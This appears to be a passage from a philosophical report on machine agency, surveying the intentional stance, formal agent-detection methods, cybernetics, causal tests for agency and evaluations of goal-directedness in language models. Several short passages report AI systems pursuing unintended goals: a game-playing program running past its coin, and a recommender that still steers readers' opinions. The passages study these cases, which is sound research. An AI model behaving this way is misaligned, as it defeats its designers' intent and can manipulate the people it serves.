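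The theory applies to people in the same way as to anything else. When we meet someone new, we assume that he is rational, and if he surprises us, we first suppose that he didn't hear or doesn't speak English. We give up the assumption only in extreme cases, and then we look for regularities in his responses, as an asylum attendant might with a patient who does the opposite of whatever anyone suggests. We predict what animals will do in the same way. If a mouse can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another, we know which way it will go without having studied mice.

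Dennett admitted that the method is circular, because we infer beliefs from behaviour by assuming desires, and desires by assuming beliefs. He thought we could start interpreting creatures on an unfamiliar planet by considering what they need to survive and assuming that natural selection has designed them well. A chess program did not evolve by natural selection, so its opponent infers its goal of checkmate from the game its makers wanted it to play.

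On this view, the three adders differ in how much it helps to suppose that they want the right total. We can predict the pocket calculator just by knowing that it is a calculator, so the supposition adds nothing. It helps much more with the clerk, because we can then predict, for instance, that she will cross out 85 and ask about a figure she can't read. Hardly anybody could follow the language model's calculation through its internal numbers, so a user who wonders what it will put after 36 + 59 does well to assume that it is trying to give the sum. Someone who knows about its training might instead predict, from the design stance, that it will continue the text in a likely way. The two predictions differ only when the likely continuation is wrong.

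### McCarthy's thermostat

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", held much the same view and applied it even to a thermostat. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) argued that saying a machine believes something is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. His thermostat has three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, that it is too hot and that it is OK, and the goal that the room should be OK. This was Searle's favourite example of what he saw as exaggerated claims for computers. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints Searle's account of asking McCarthy what his thermostat believed and hearing much the same list.

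McCarthy admitted that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it, and that he had chosen the example partly to provoke. But he saw some benefit in doing so. Thermostats measure temperature in different ways, and the same three beliefs describe them all. If someone cuts the wires to the furnace, it may help the repairer to say that the thermostat still knows the room is too cold. When the upstairs of his own house overheated, McCarthy asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was too cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was. Neither was mistaken, and a plumber traced the problem to a stuck valve. McCarthy's questions about beliefs had suggested two sensible places to look, but the fault was in a part that nobody would describe as having beliefs.

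The case for the intentional stance is stronger when a machine is harder to follow. Even someone with a complete listing of a program may be unable to observe its current state, and a simulation of the program in its surroundings might run a billion times too slowly. McCarthy gave an extreme example using Life, the mathematician John Conway's grid of cells that switch on or off according to how many of their neighbours are on. He imagined robots made of patterns of cells that know the rules of their world and its exact starting state. They could simulate its history but never catch up with the present. No general shortcut can exist, because a robot could use it to predict its own next move and then do something else. McCarthy claimed, without a proof, that a robot competing with others would need to ascribe beliefs and purposes to them. If so, even complete knowledge of physics wouldn't make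 the intentional stance unnecessary.

McCarthy thought some ascriptions of belief were better than others. He wanted the beliefs to be fairly consistent, to change sensibly with new information, and to explain the machine's behaviour as the pursuit of goals. He also preferred to ascribe as few beliefs as possible, and so none to a stone. He expected ascribing beliefs to be like solving a cryptogram. We never prove that a solution is the only one, but we almost never find a second unless the message is very short.

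McCarthy also proposed a test for *deliberate action*. An output is deliberate if it would have been different had the machine's intentions been different. To apply the test, we need a theory in which we can change the intentions and leave everything else as it was. Two ski instructors may disagree about whether a pupil fell because he didn't bend his knees, but a film of the fall can settle it because they share a theory of skiing. McCarthy thought that deliberate action has a definite meaning within an approximate theory of this kind, but may seem not to exist in a complete description of the world. He suggested that a machine intends to do something if it believes that it will do it and that it could do otherwise. His thermostat doesn't meet this condition, since its three beliefs are all about the room. The condition requires beliefs about oneself, as Baker's account of intention does,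 but McCarthy expected that programs could have them.

### Calculating the probability that something is an agent

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice of stance into a calculation. They left out the design stance and compared two kinds of description. A *device* description gives a rule that leads from inputs to outputs, and an *agent* description gives a goal that the outputs serve. "Device" is close in meaning to "operation" as used in this report, except that it does not specify who decides whether the process has gone right.

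A falling stone is a device, because Newton's laws directly predict that it falls along a parabola, while "it wants to reach the ground" leaves the parabola unexplained. A thermostat is on the borderline, since "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. AlphaGo's policy network, which picks Go moves without searching ahead, is at the other extreme. Its description as a device is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot.

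In the formal version, an observer has watched a system receive inputs *x* and give outputs *y*. She has a stock of device descriptions, each of which assigns a probability to those outputs, and she averages these probabilities, giving more weight to descriptions she thought likelier at the outset. The result is *M*<sub>d</sub>. She does the same with a stock of goals, asking how probable the outputs would be if the system pursued each goal with occasional mistakes, and this gives her *M*<sub>g</sub>. If she started with even odds, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, tells her that

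$$P(\text{agent} \mid x, y) = \frac{M_g(y \mid x)}{M_g(y \mid x) + M_d(y \mid x)}$$

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves through a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Their device descriptions let each move depend only on the previous move and on what is in front of the triangle, which still allows about 10<sup>14</sup> different fixed rules. The only goals on the list were the four balloons. The scores in the table measure how improbable the path is under each model. A lower score is better, and each additional unit means the path is about 2.7 times less probable.

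| Path of the triangle | Device score | Agent score | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | 0.00 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 1.00 |
| Reaches the blue balloon by a roundabout route | 83.53 | 72.04 | 1.00 |
| Turns when it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | 0.00 |
| Heads for one balloon, then switches to another | 64.49 | 30.30 | 1.00 |
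| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 0.08 |

The roundabout route took 66 steps where 36 would have been enough. Yet the odds in favour of "agent" are about 100,000 to 1 for this path and only about 900 to 1 for the direct one, because the longer path provides more evidence. The probability measures how confident the observer should be. It does not measure how well the system pursues its goal or whether either model is any good. For the random path, the probability of "device" is 0.92, but an observer who gave each direction a one in four chance at every step would have scored 138.6, better than both models.

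Two of the results depend heavily on which possibilities the observer considers. For the path that changes direction halfway, the agent score in the table comes from a model that lets agents change their goals. If goals can't change, the score is 92.14 and the path looks like a device's. Someone watching the triangle turn at walls might say that it wants to avoid them. Orseau and colleagues reply that the reactive rule "turn right at a wall" is simple enough to remove the appearance of purpose. That is reasonable, but their list of goals didn't include "avoid walls", so the calculation never compared the two explanations.

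The experimenter could make the triangle follow any chosen sequence of moves, so if anybody wanted it to reach the magenta balloon, it was probably the experimenter. The formula uses only inputs and outputs, so it can't distinguish a triangle that seeks balloons from one that somebody is steering towards them.

An example invented for this report shows how far two observers can disagree about the same behaviour. Suppose a system makes ten moves, and the first observer's goal model gives each move a probability of 0.8 while the device model gives it 0.5. The probability of the whole sequence is then 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.107, under the goal model and 0.5<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.001, under the device model. With even starting odds, the probability that the system is an agent is 0.107 / (0.107 + 0.001), or about 0.99. A second observer has the same starting odds and goal model, but a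 better device model that gives each move 0.9. The sequence then has a probability of 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.349, under her device model, so her probability that the system is an agent is 0.107 / (0.107 + 0.349), or about 0.24.

The system is the same in both calculations, and more evidence of the same kind wouldn't make the observers agree. After a hundred such steps, the first would be practically certain that the system is an agent, and the second would put the chance below one in 100,000. But the second observer has been predicting the moves better all along, and if the first used her device model, he would have a good reason to change his mind. So the verdict depends on what an observer knows, and she can't simply choose it.

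The starting weights are harder to defend. Orseau and colleagues consider weighting every possible program by its length, so that each extra bit halves the weight. They also consider penalizing programs that take a long time to run. In that version, agent descriptions aren't penalized for the time spent planning, and they warn that everything may then look like an agent. Their remedy is to penalize goals more heavily, for example by counting each goal's length twice. They may have good reason to prefer the resulting verdicts, but the formula doesn't provide that reason.

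### How much the observer supplies

Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that choices like these are unavoidable. They start from a common definition of an agent as something that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to reach that goal. In their view, no one can check any of these conditions without first making a commitment that the system itself does not determine. They call a set of such commitments a *reference frame*.

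The boundary between an agent and its surroundings can be drawn in different places. In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a stick in a person's hand may count as part of the person or of the surroundings. The source of an action depends on which variables we use to describe the causes, as the researchers who define agents by causal tests acknowledge. We can also say that a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees has the goal of setting the temperature to 20 degrees, or that a rock aims to convince everyone that it is a rock. A goal that values every outcome equally fits any behaviour, so we need some further principle to pick out the meaningful goals. Whether something adapts likewise depends on what we count as adaptation. A program that always responds to the same situation in the same way is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if its rule has to change.

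Abel and colleagues say that their argument is purely philosophical and that a formal proof is still to come. The argument is more convincing for some conditions than for others. Whether the stick is included seems to depend on which system we are asking about, and the question may have a definite answer for each system. They anticipate this reply and say that their case doesn't rest on the boundary alone. But they also call the commitments arbitrary, and agency could depend on a choice without every choice being equally good. A car's speed depends on a frame of reference, and physics has rules for converting it from one frame to another. Nobody has yet supplied such rules for agency. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, though they suggest predictive power as one possible principle.

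The mathematics of goals supports part of this view. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, consider an observer who knows exactly how a system would respond to any sequence of inputs. The observer imagines a world for the system, whatever its real surroundings, with a signal that marks success. If the system's behaviour maximises the chance of at least one success in that world, the observer may treat the imagined world as what the system believes and the success as what it wants.

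On these terms every system has at least one reading as an agent, though it may be trivial. If a system is deterministic, meaning that it always responds to the same history in the same way, there is even a reading that fits its behaviour and no other behaviour. The observer only has to imagine a world in which the system could not succeed by doing anything else. McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for attempts to recognize agents by their behaviour, and they cite the work of Orseau's group as an example of such an attempt. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), who give the proofs in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, rightly add that the earlier method worked by assuming well-defined classes of agents and non-agents. This explains the poor agent score of the triangle that ran in circles, which would have been much better if "keep running in circles" had been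 among the goals.

Less contrived interpretations can also fit the same behavior equally well. One of their examples can be put as a treasure hunt. A player either finds a treasure on her first move and lands in room X, or misses it and lands in room Y, and she can't tell the rooms apart. Turning left in X would find a second treasure, and turning right in Y would find a first. She wants at least one. Even if she is in X nine times out of ten, she should turn right, because in X she already has a treasure and her choice there doesn't matter. An observer who sees her turn right could say that she believes she is in Y, or that she thinks she is probably in X but doesn't care what happens there. Both fit everything she does, yet in ordinary terms they are quite different states of mind. McCarthy's hope that there would almost never be rival solutions does not hold in this framework.

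McGregor and colleagues acknowledge two gaps in their framework. It identifies which readings are possible but not yet which are better, and they suspect that the answer lies in the limits on what real systems can compute. It also can't distinguish between beliefs that are true in the same circumstances. Someone can believe that there are seven biscuits in a jar without believing that the square of their number is 49, but the framework treats these as one belief. Anscombe's man with the saw doesn't know that the plank is Smith's. The same limitation would keep this formal version of the intentional stance from identifying the description under which he acts, although a richer version might identify it.

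### Who observes the observer

*The Intentional Stance* (2014), a blog post, objects that Dennett's approach is circular. One way to develop the objection is to ask whether taking the stance is itself an action. It sounds like one, since Dennett describes the observer as adopting a strategy for pragmatic reasons. If her opponent's move is an action only because she finds it useful to treat it as one, then her choice of strategy would need a second observer to make it an action, and the second observer's choice would need a third. Either the series never ends, or it ends with someone who acts whether or not anyone describes her that way.

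Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, defines goal-directed behaviour as a process in which many different starting states lead to a few final ones, and argues that we find it only if we draw the boundaries of a system in the right place. In James Clerk Maxwell's thought experiment, a demon opens and closes a door between two chambers of gas so that all the molecules collect on one side. If we leave out the demon, the gas appears to have the goal of shrinking. If we include the demon and its memory, which records where the molecules came from, the appearance of a goal disappears. Samengo concludes that observers construct purposeful agents. But she also says that observing goals is itself goal-directed, and admits that she can't complete her account when the agent is oneself.

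Part of the regress disappears because Dennett defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour someone *can* predict by ascribing beliefs and desires. The chess player is an intentional system even if nobody is trying to predict her, just as sugar is soluble even if nobody ever puts it in water. The theory can do without an actual observer, although Dennett's remark that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to someone's strategies suggests otherwise.

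Another reply is that the observer might be a machine. McCarthy expected that a program for planning trips would have to ascribe knowledge to travel agents and airline computers, and Orseau and colleagues wrote their formula for a mechanical observer. A computer can apply Bayes' rule without anyone first deciding whether the computer acts. Still, somebody has to interpret its output as the probability that a system is an agent. If the computer only performs an operation, the people who set it up decide what the number stands for and whether it is correct. The reply works only if the machine can determine these things for itself, or if the physical facts alone determine them.

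These replies stop the series of observers, but they don't explain how the chess player knows what she is doing. She knows because she decides to predict the computer, not because she watches herself at the board and concludes that "predicting the computer" is the most economical description of her behaviour. If she gets muddled and predicts the wrong piece, the mistake is in what she did. Anscombe calls such knowledge practical, and a theory about when descriptions help other people predict her wasn't designed to explain it.

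A defender of the observer's view can say that a person does interpret herself, but too quickly to notice. Samengo conjectures that brains create selves by the same principles they use to ascribe agency to other things, but with far more information. The shoppers who explained their choices by differences that did not exist lend this some support, since they seem to have guessed at their reasons as a bystander would. But the conjecture would also have to explain how a person who misjudges why she chose an item may still know, without guessing, that she is choosing it.

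### Dennett's reply that the patterns are real

Dennett held that beliefs and desires are patterns in what people and machines do, and do not exist only in the mind of the observer. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he argued that a pattern exists in data if there is a more efficient way to describe the data than listing them piece by piece, whether or not anyone has found it. One of his examples is a row of black and white bars printed with different amounts of random error. The bars remain a pattern as long as "bars, with these exceptions" is shorter than a list of all the dots. He also used Conway's Game of Life, in which a small group of cells called a glider can seem to glide across the grid, although each cell only switches on and off. Someone who sees the glider can predict where it will be without calculating every cell.

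Dennett's standard helps with some of the earlier difficulties. The observer who won't ascribe goals to a chess computer is missing something that would help her, and it is there whether or not she accepts it. The standard also excludes the emptiest of the readings that McGregor and colleagues allow. If an observer says that a system wants to do exactly what it does, he has to list everything it does to state the goal, so the goal is no shorter than a full description of the behavior, whereas "It wants to win at Go" is much shorter.

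Appealing to patterns helps less when several patterns are equally good. The philosopher of science James McAllister notes that data contain many patterns, and that we need some way to tell which are evidence of anything in the world. Dennett thought it very unlikely that two interpretations would do equally well over an entity's whole history, but said that if they did, no deeper fact would decide between them. Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how realist this position is and proposes a stricter test, under which a system has a pattern to the extent that a short program can translate the system's physical states into it. A program's length depends partly on the programming language, so the observer still has some choice. That choice matters less when the difference in length is large, as it would be between AlphaGo's goal and a list of all its moves.

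Even when any competent observer would find a pattern in what a system does, the pattern may not make it the system's own action. By Dennett's standard, the triangle's path to the magenta balloon has a goal, and the goal is the same whether the triangle finds its own way or the experimenter chooses every step. In the second case the purpose is the experimenter's, just as the sum is the customer's when she uses a calculator. To tell the two cases apart, we would have to look at what produces the moves and what would happen if someone put a wall in the way.

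## The view that agency lies in how a system is organised

If the experimenter put a wall in front of the triangle, a triangle that was finding its own way to the balloon would go round the wall, while one following a fixed list of moves would bump into it. Many scientists and philosophers think that this difference belongs to the triangle and doesn't depend on how observers describe it. On their view, a system is a source of action because of how its parts work together or because of the history that produced it, though they disagree about which features matter. The oldest proposal is feedback, which raises the question of whose purpose explains what a machine does.

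### Torpedoes and feedback

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, a short essay that grew out of this work was central to the founding of cybernetics, a field that studied complex systems. In that essay, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) called behaviour purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed towards a goal, meaning a final condition in which the behaving object reaches a definite relation to another object or event.

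They denied that every machine is purposeful in this sense. Engineers design a roulette wheel to have no goal. A clock serves its maker's purpose, but its hands don't move towards any final position. A gun can serve a purpose, but someone can also fire it at random. They held, however, that a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is intrinsically purposeful, because it uses *negative feedback*. It uses signals from the target to detect how far off course it is, and steers to reduce the error.

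Feedback can also fail by overcorrecting. A machine that chases a moving light may swing too far, receive a stronger signal to turn back, and then swing even further the other way. Patients with a damaged cerebellum make very similar movements when they lift a glass of water to their mouths, and the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that the cerebellum controls the feedback in purposeful movement. If they were right, the patient and the machine are alike in their organisation, and this likeness does not depend on how an observer describes them.

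"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943), by Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow, defines purposeful behaviour as behaviour that "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal. This wording suggests that purpose depends on the observer's interpretation, and the three writers admitted that the definition was vague. But they argued that the purpose of a voluntary act is a physiological fact. Someone who decides to drink selects the purpose, and the muscles follow without separate commands.

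Richard Taylor, who later denied that acid is an agent, was not persuaded. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, pointed out that by their definition of behaviour even a static object "behaves" if other things move around it. His more serious objection was that nobody can identify the goal of a lifeless thing's movements without tacitly bringing in human purposes. For example, we could say that the goal of a torpedo that steers by sound is the noise, the ship, the enemy's ship or the explosion. If it turns towards a friendly ship with louder engines, its feedback is working properly, but the navy that fired it will call this a failure.

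The objection is only partly right. The torpedo turns if we move the noise and keeps its course if we change the ship's flag, so its mechanism fits some descriptions of its goal better than others. But whether hitting the friendly ship is a success or a failure depends on what the navy wanted, not on the mechanism.

In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener reply to Taylor's criticism of their earlier paper. In a passage quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*, they describe a car that follows a man along a road to run him down, and ask what important difference it makes to our analysis of the car's behaviour whether a human being or a mechanism is steering. It makes little difference to the man, but a large one to the police, who can ask a driver why she did it but would have to look for whoever had set the mechanism. In the exchange that followed, Taylor explained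 purpose by a desire together with a belief about how to satisfy it, much as Davidson later explained action. He allowed that both could be tacit, just as a man whose chair collapses can be said to have believed it would hold him. Seven years before Anscombe's book, he also remarked that an agent does not need to infer his own purpose by watching his behaviour.

Some cyberneticians came to see agents as part of our descriptions of the world. In Principia Cybernetica Web's *Agent*, Valentin Turchin treats an agent as something we introduce to model what happens in the world, and he counts even a Newtonian force as one. Anyone who wants to treat agency as a fact about the system itself needs to identify a feature that distinguishes a torpedo from a force, and preferably one that makes the torpedo's failures attributable to the torpedo.

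### Norms that come from staying alive

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde based their model of an agent on very simple forms of life. They defined agency as an autonomous organisation that adaptively regulates its exchange with its surroundings and helps to sustain itself by doing so. A bacterium that swims towards sugar is an example. Its chemistry builds a membrane, the membrane holds that chemistry together, and the sugar sustains both.

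They required *individuality*, which means that the system must itself produce the boundary between it and everything else. A bacterium's own activity maintains the difference between it and the sugar outside its membrane, so nobody has to decide whether the sugar is part of the bacterium. A thermostat has a boundary only because a manufacturer put its parts in a box. An observer could equally count the thermostat, the furnace and the pipes as a single device, as McCarthy's plumber had to do.

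They also required an *asymmetry* in the exchange. A leaf and the wind affect each other, but the leaf does nothing to regulate the effect, whereas the bacterium changes how it swims. Regulation matters more than the source of the energy. Rosenblueth and colleagues had classed a bird's soaring as passive because the air provides the lift, but a soaring bird still controls the exchange by adjusting its wings.

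Finally, the system must regulate the exchange according to *norms* of its own. Swimming away from the sugar would be bad for the bacterium even if no biologist had ever lived, because it may starve. This answers Taylor directly and meets Dretske's demand for relevance to the system itself.

The account explains why something can count as a failure for the system itself, which feedback alone doesn't explain. It explains much less about the clerk, who won't die from writing 85 for 36 + 59. If she deliberately wrote 85 to save a friend from ruin, she might lose her job, but she would still be acting. People also act for reasons that lead to their deaths. A defender can extend the idea to other things that sustain themselves, such as habits and social roles, but the norms of addition still don't follow from anybody's need to keep going. The bacterium also has no description of what it is doing.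 It may be the source of its swimming without being an agent in the sense that Anscombe's "Why?" picks out.

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde held that any system with the right organisation would be an agent, whether or not it was alive. On their account, a machine isn't ruled out by what it is made of.

### Whether a system would change course

Another way to remove the observer's role is to experiment. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets a price to maximise its profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to cost. A rock that happens to fit a pipe reduces the flow as well as anything could, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues use the rock to argue that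 the method of Orseau and colleagues can mistake a lucky fit for a goal.

Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but there is ice, and it ends up on the side it chose with probability *p* = 0.75 and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese either by going right when the cheese is there or by slipping left when the cheese is on the left, so its chance is

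$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

Choosing left gives it 0.30. The experimenter then changes *q* to 0.1, so that the cheese is usually on the left, and gives the mouse enough trials to find out. Choosing right is now worth 0.30 and choosing left 0.70. If the mouse switches, its rule for choosing depends on where the cheese tends to be. The experimenter can also return *q* to its original value and make the ice worse, so that the mouse usually slips. The mouse should then switch again.

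A further experiment separates what the mouse wants from its means of getting it. The experimenter stops the mouse's position from affecting whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse wanted the cheese, changes in the ice should no longer affect its choices, because being on the right was only a way to reach the cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn these experiments into an algorithm and prove that, under stated assumptions, it correctly identifies which variables are decisions and which are the goals they serve.

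A thermostat passes the feedback test but fails this one. If someone opens a window, the room cools and the thermostat turns on the heater. But if someone alters the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat switches it on at 15 degrees, the temperature falls to 14, and the thermostat leaves it on. The device corrects for disturbances but not for a change in what its own output does. The torpedo would fail in the same way if its rudder were connected backwards, since every correction would increase the error.

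If the designers had known about the altered heater, however, they would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, though the thermostat alone is not. They give a similar verdict on most systems trained by trial and error, because the training process adapts to changes and the finished program generally does not. For example, if a program has learned to steer a car in a video game and someone swaps the left and right controls after training, it will keep driving off the road. If the makers had swapped the controls before training, the program would have learned to steer with them reversed.

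Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight, because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. But it complicates the question of whose purpose is at work. A process that includes a team of engineers unsurprisingly contains an agent, and the calculator passes too if we add its manufacturer. The experimenter steering the triangle also passes, since he would steer it round a new wall.

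*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) examines only the finished machine, not its history. A POMDP is a decision problem in which the decision-maker sees only part of the situation, and the method looks for a consistent way to interpret a machine's internal states as beliefs about the hidden part. But even a machine with no outputs can be interpreted as influencing its imagined surroundings, and these "actions" exist only in the interpretation. Leaving out the history therefore gives the interpreter a larger role again.

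A language model is harder to classify than the driving program. Its makers may have stopped adjusting it, but a user can still tell it in plain words that the command for deleting a file now archives the file. Kenton and colleagues point out that we can easily explain such a change to a human being, and they expect the human to adapt. If the model then chooses differently because the command's effect has changed, it has done the same. Someone could object that the model is applying the same fixed rule as before to a longer text. But the same objection would apply to the clerk if we described her as following one enormous rule for responding to whatever she hears.

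Passing the test also doesn't establish action in the full sense, because the test is too easy. An engineer could add a routine to a thermostat that checks which way the temperature moves and reverses the switch if it moves the wrong way. The thermostat would then adapt, but it still couldn't tell anyone what it was doing.

### Reward and policy

The driving program learned by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries things and a number called the *reward* measures how well it has done. The program's *policy* is its rule for choosing an output in each situation. Training adjusts the policy so that choices followed by more reward become more likely. It usually seeks to maximise the total reward over a series of steps, so the program can learn to accept a loss now for a gain later.

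Reinforcement learning differs from training in which somebody supplies the right output for each input. A program that learns to label photographs handles them one at a time, and its labels don't affect which photograph comes next. In reinforcement learning, an output changes the situation the program is in next. The philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that this difference gives the two kinds of system different claims to agency, because only reinforcement learning is sensitive to what an output is good for.

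In *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency*, Butlin holds that reinforcement learning systems meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency, and that those which use a model of their surroundings to search ahead can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons. An invented example of two delivery robots shows why having a model might matter. The first robot has learned from thousands of trips that turning left at the lift tends to bring reward. The second uses a map to work out where each turn would lead and picks the route that ends at the depot. If the depot moves overnight and someone corrects the map, the first robot keeps turning left until enough wasted trips have altered its policy, while the second goes to the new depot on its first trip.

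The second robot turns right because its map represents the right turn as leading to the depot and it assigns a high value to being there. These two states are close to Davidson's belief and desire, and they cause the turn in a regular way, unlike those of the climber whose nerves loosened his grip. The robot would pass Kenton and colleagues' test without help from its makers, provided it could keep its own map up to date. "Going to the depot" could be a description under which it acts, since that corresponds to something in its search, while "wearing out the carpet" does not. But the robot might run the search without anything that counts as knowing what it is doing, and Butlin's conditions don't require Anscombe's practical knowledge.

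Parts of a reinforcement learning system can have different goals. In a common design, an *actor* chooses outputs on the advice of a *critic*, which predicts how much reward each output will bring. When Kenton and colleagues apply their method to this design, they find two agents, an actor whose only goal is to follow the critic's advice and a critic whose goal is to predict the reward accurately. A coarser description has one agent, whose goal is to get the reward. They regard both descriptions as accurate, so even a causal test doesn't give a single count of the agents in a machine.

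Developers first train language models to predict text, which is much like labelling photographs. They often add reinforcement learning afterwards, and to that extent Butlin's argument applies to the resulting model. Whether the model also searches ahead depends on what it does between reading a request and answering it.

### Whose goal is the reward?

The main objection to counting the result as the robot's own action is that an engineer chose the number that its training increased. Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, explains that computer scientists commonly call anything that maps perceptions to actions an agent, and that people outside the system define its goals. Philosophers typically require an agent to set its own goals and deliberate about its intentions. By that standard, the robot goes to the depot for the company's reasons.

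Human goals have outside origins too. Nobody chose to feel hunger, and the clerk cares about correct totals because a teacher and an employer made sure she would. If an outside origin disqualified a goal, people would have no goals of their own either. This defeats the simple version of the objection, but outside origins differ. Natural selection gave us hunger without wanting anything, so nobody else's purpose could explain why a hungry man eats. When an engineer sets a reward, we can explain the robot's trip completely by saying what she wanted. The teacher and the employer are closer to the engineer, since they did want something, but the clerk can ask whether the totals are worth caring about and resign if she decides they aren't. A robot that could raise the same question about the depot would have a much better claim to the goal.

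The objection also assumes that a trained system has the goal its designers chose, which isn't always true. In an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, a program learned to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the program often ran past it to the right-hand end, which no one had wanted it to do.

Kenton and colleagues describe a less obvious case. Suppose designers worry that a system for recommending articles will push readers towards extreme opinions, because readers who hold such opinions click more predictably. They therefore reward the system for the clicks that a model of the reader predicts, rather than for actual clicks. If that model was trained on past readers' clicks, a change in how people react to articles would change the predictions, and so the system's policy. By the causal test, the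 system still influences opinions in a goal-directed way, despite this precaution.

Cases like these show that a machine's behaviour can have a goal that no designer intended, but not that the machine sets the standard for its own success. The researchers decided that running past the coin was a mistake, and they could have retrained the program until it stopped doing so. When a person and a robot work towards the same result, the algorithm that applies the causal test also wrongly assigns all their decisions to one agent, a fault that Kenton and colleagues hope to correct.

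### Goal-directedness in language models

Researchers have begun to measure how far language models pursue the goals that users give them. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They wanted to separate unwillingness from inability, since a model that fails at a task might be doing its best. Their measure is

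$$\text{GD} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{result with full use of capabilities} - \text{random result}}$$

Suppose a model has to build the highest tower it can from two blocks. Random pairs average 15 cm, and the model would average 17 cm if it used all its measuring skill. Its actual towers average 16 cm, halfway between the two, so its score is 1/2.

The blocks in the experiment were simulated, and each was between 5 and 10 cm high. A model could measure a block any number of times, but every measurement contained random error. Everitt and colleagues first tested the skills separately, for example by asking only for the height of one block. They used the results to simulate how well each model would do on a larger task if it applied the same skills. Besides the two-block tower, they asked for two towers of equal height. Sometimes one action in five went wrong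 at random and irrelevant Wikipedia passages interrupted the work.

The tests covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, but most of the models failed to use their full abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements when it needed the blocks' heights to build a tower than when measuring height was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and went ahead without them. The length of the text did not explain the decline. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its performance somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made its performance worse.

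The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, and in much the same order when a tower kept falling down and they could choose whether to rebuild it. Everitt and colleagues take this as evidence that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. But the evidence comes from one simple environment and from models that newer ones have since replaced. The researchers also measured only how far the models pursued the goal in their instructions. Training may have given a model a background goal of keeping its answers short, which might lead it to stop measuring early.

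A high score does not show that a system acts. A pocket calculator applies all of its small ability to every sum, so it would score 1 on a suitable test of addition. The clerk, who gets bored partway through a long invoice, would score lower. The measure assumes that there is a goal and measures how much effort goes into it, but the dispute over machines is partly about whether the goal belongs to the system.

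*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) comes closer to the causal test because it changes the agent's environment and checks whether the behaviour still fits the goal. The agent coped with changes that left the task equally hard, and with tasks that required it to achieve one thing in order to achieve another. The difficulty of the task affected its behaviour, but so did goal-like cues that had nothing to do with the task. The study also uses *probes*, which test whether information about the goal can be read from the model's internal activity before and after it reasons. Probes are a way to look for something like the map in the second delivery robot. However, a probe can find information that the model never uses, so a convincing result would also need an experiment in which altering the internal state changed the behaviour to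 match.

### A necessary condition

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, think that behaviour is a poor guide to agency, because very different mechanisms can produce it. They also reject the view that agency depends on an observer's frame, since it could then no longer be an objective feature of a system. They sort systems by how they process information. A Class I system responds to its present input and has no memory. A Class II system has a memory, so its response also depends on earlier inputs, but the rule by which it responds stays fixed. In a Class III system, the rule itself changes with the system's own activity:

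$$R_t = T_t[I_t] + \varepsilon_t, \qquad T_{t+1} = G(T_t, R_t)$$

Here *I* is the input, *R* the response, *T* the rule that turns input into response, and *ε* random error. In the second equation, each response helps to determine the rule for the next input. Kagan and colleagues propose that being a Class III system is necessary but not sufficient for agency.

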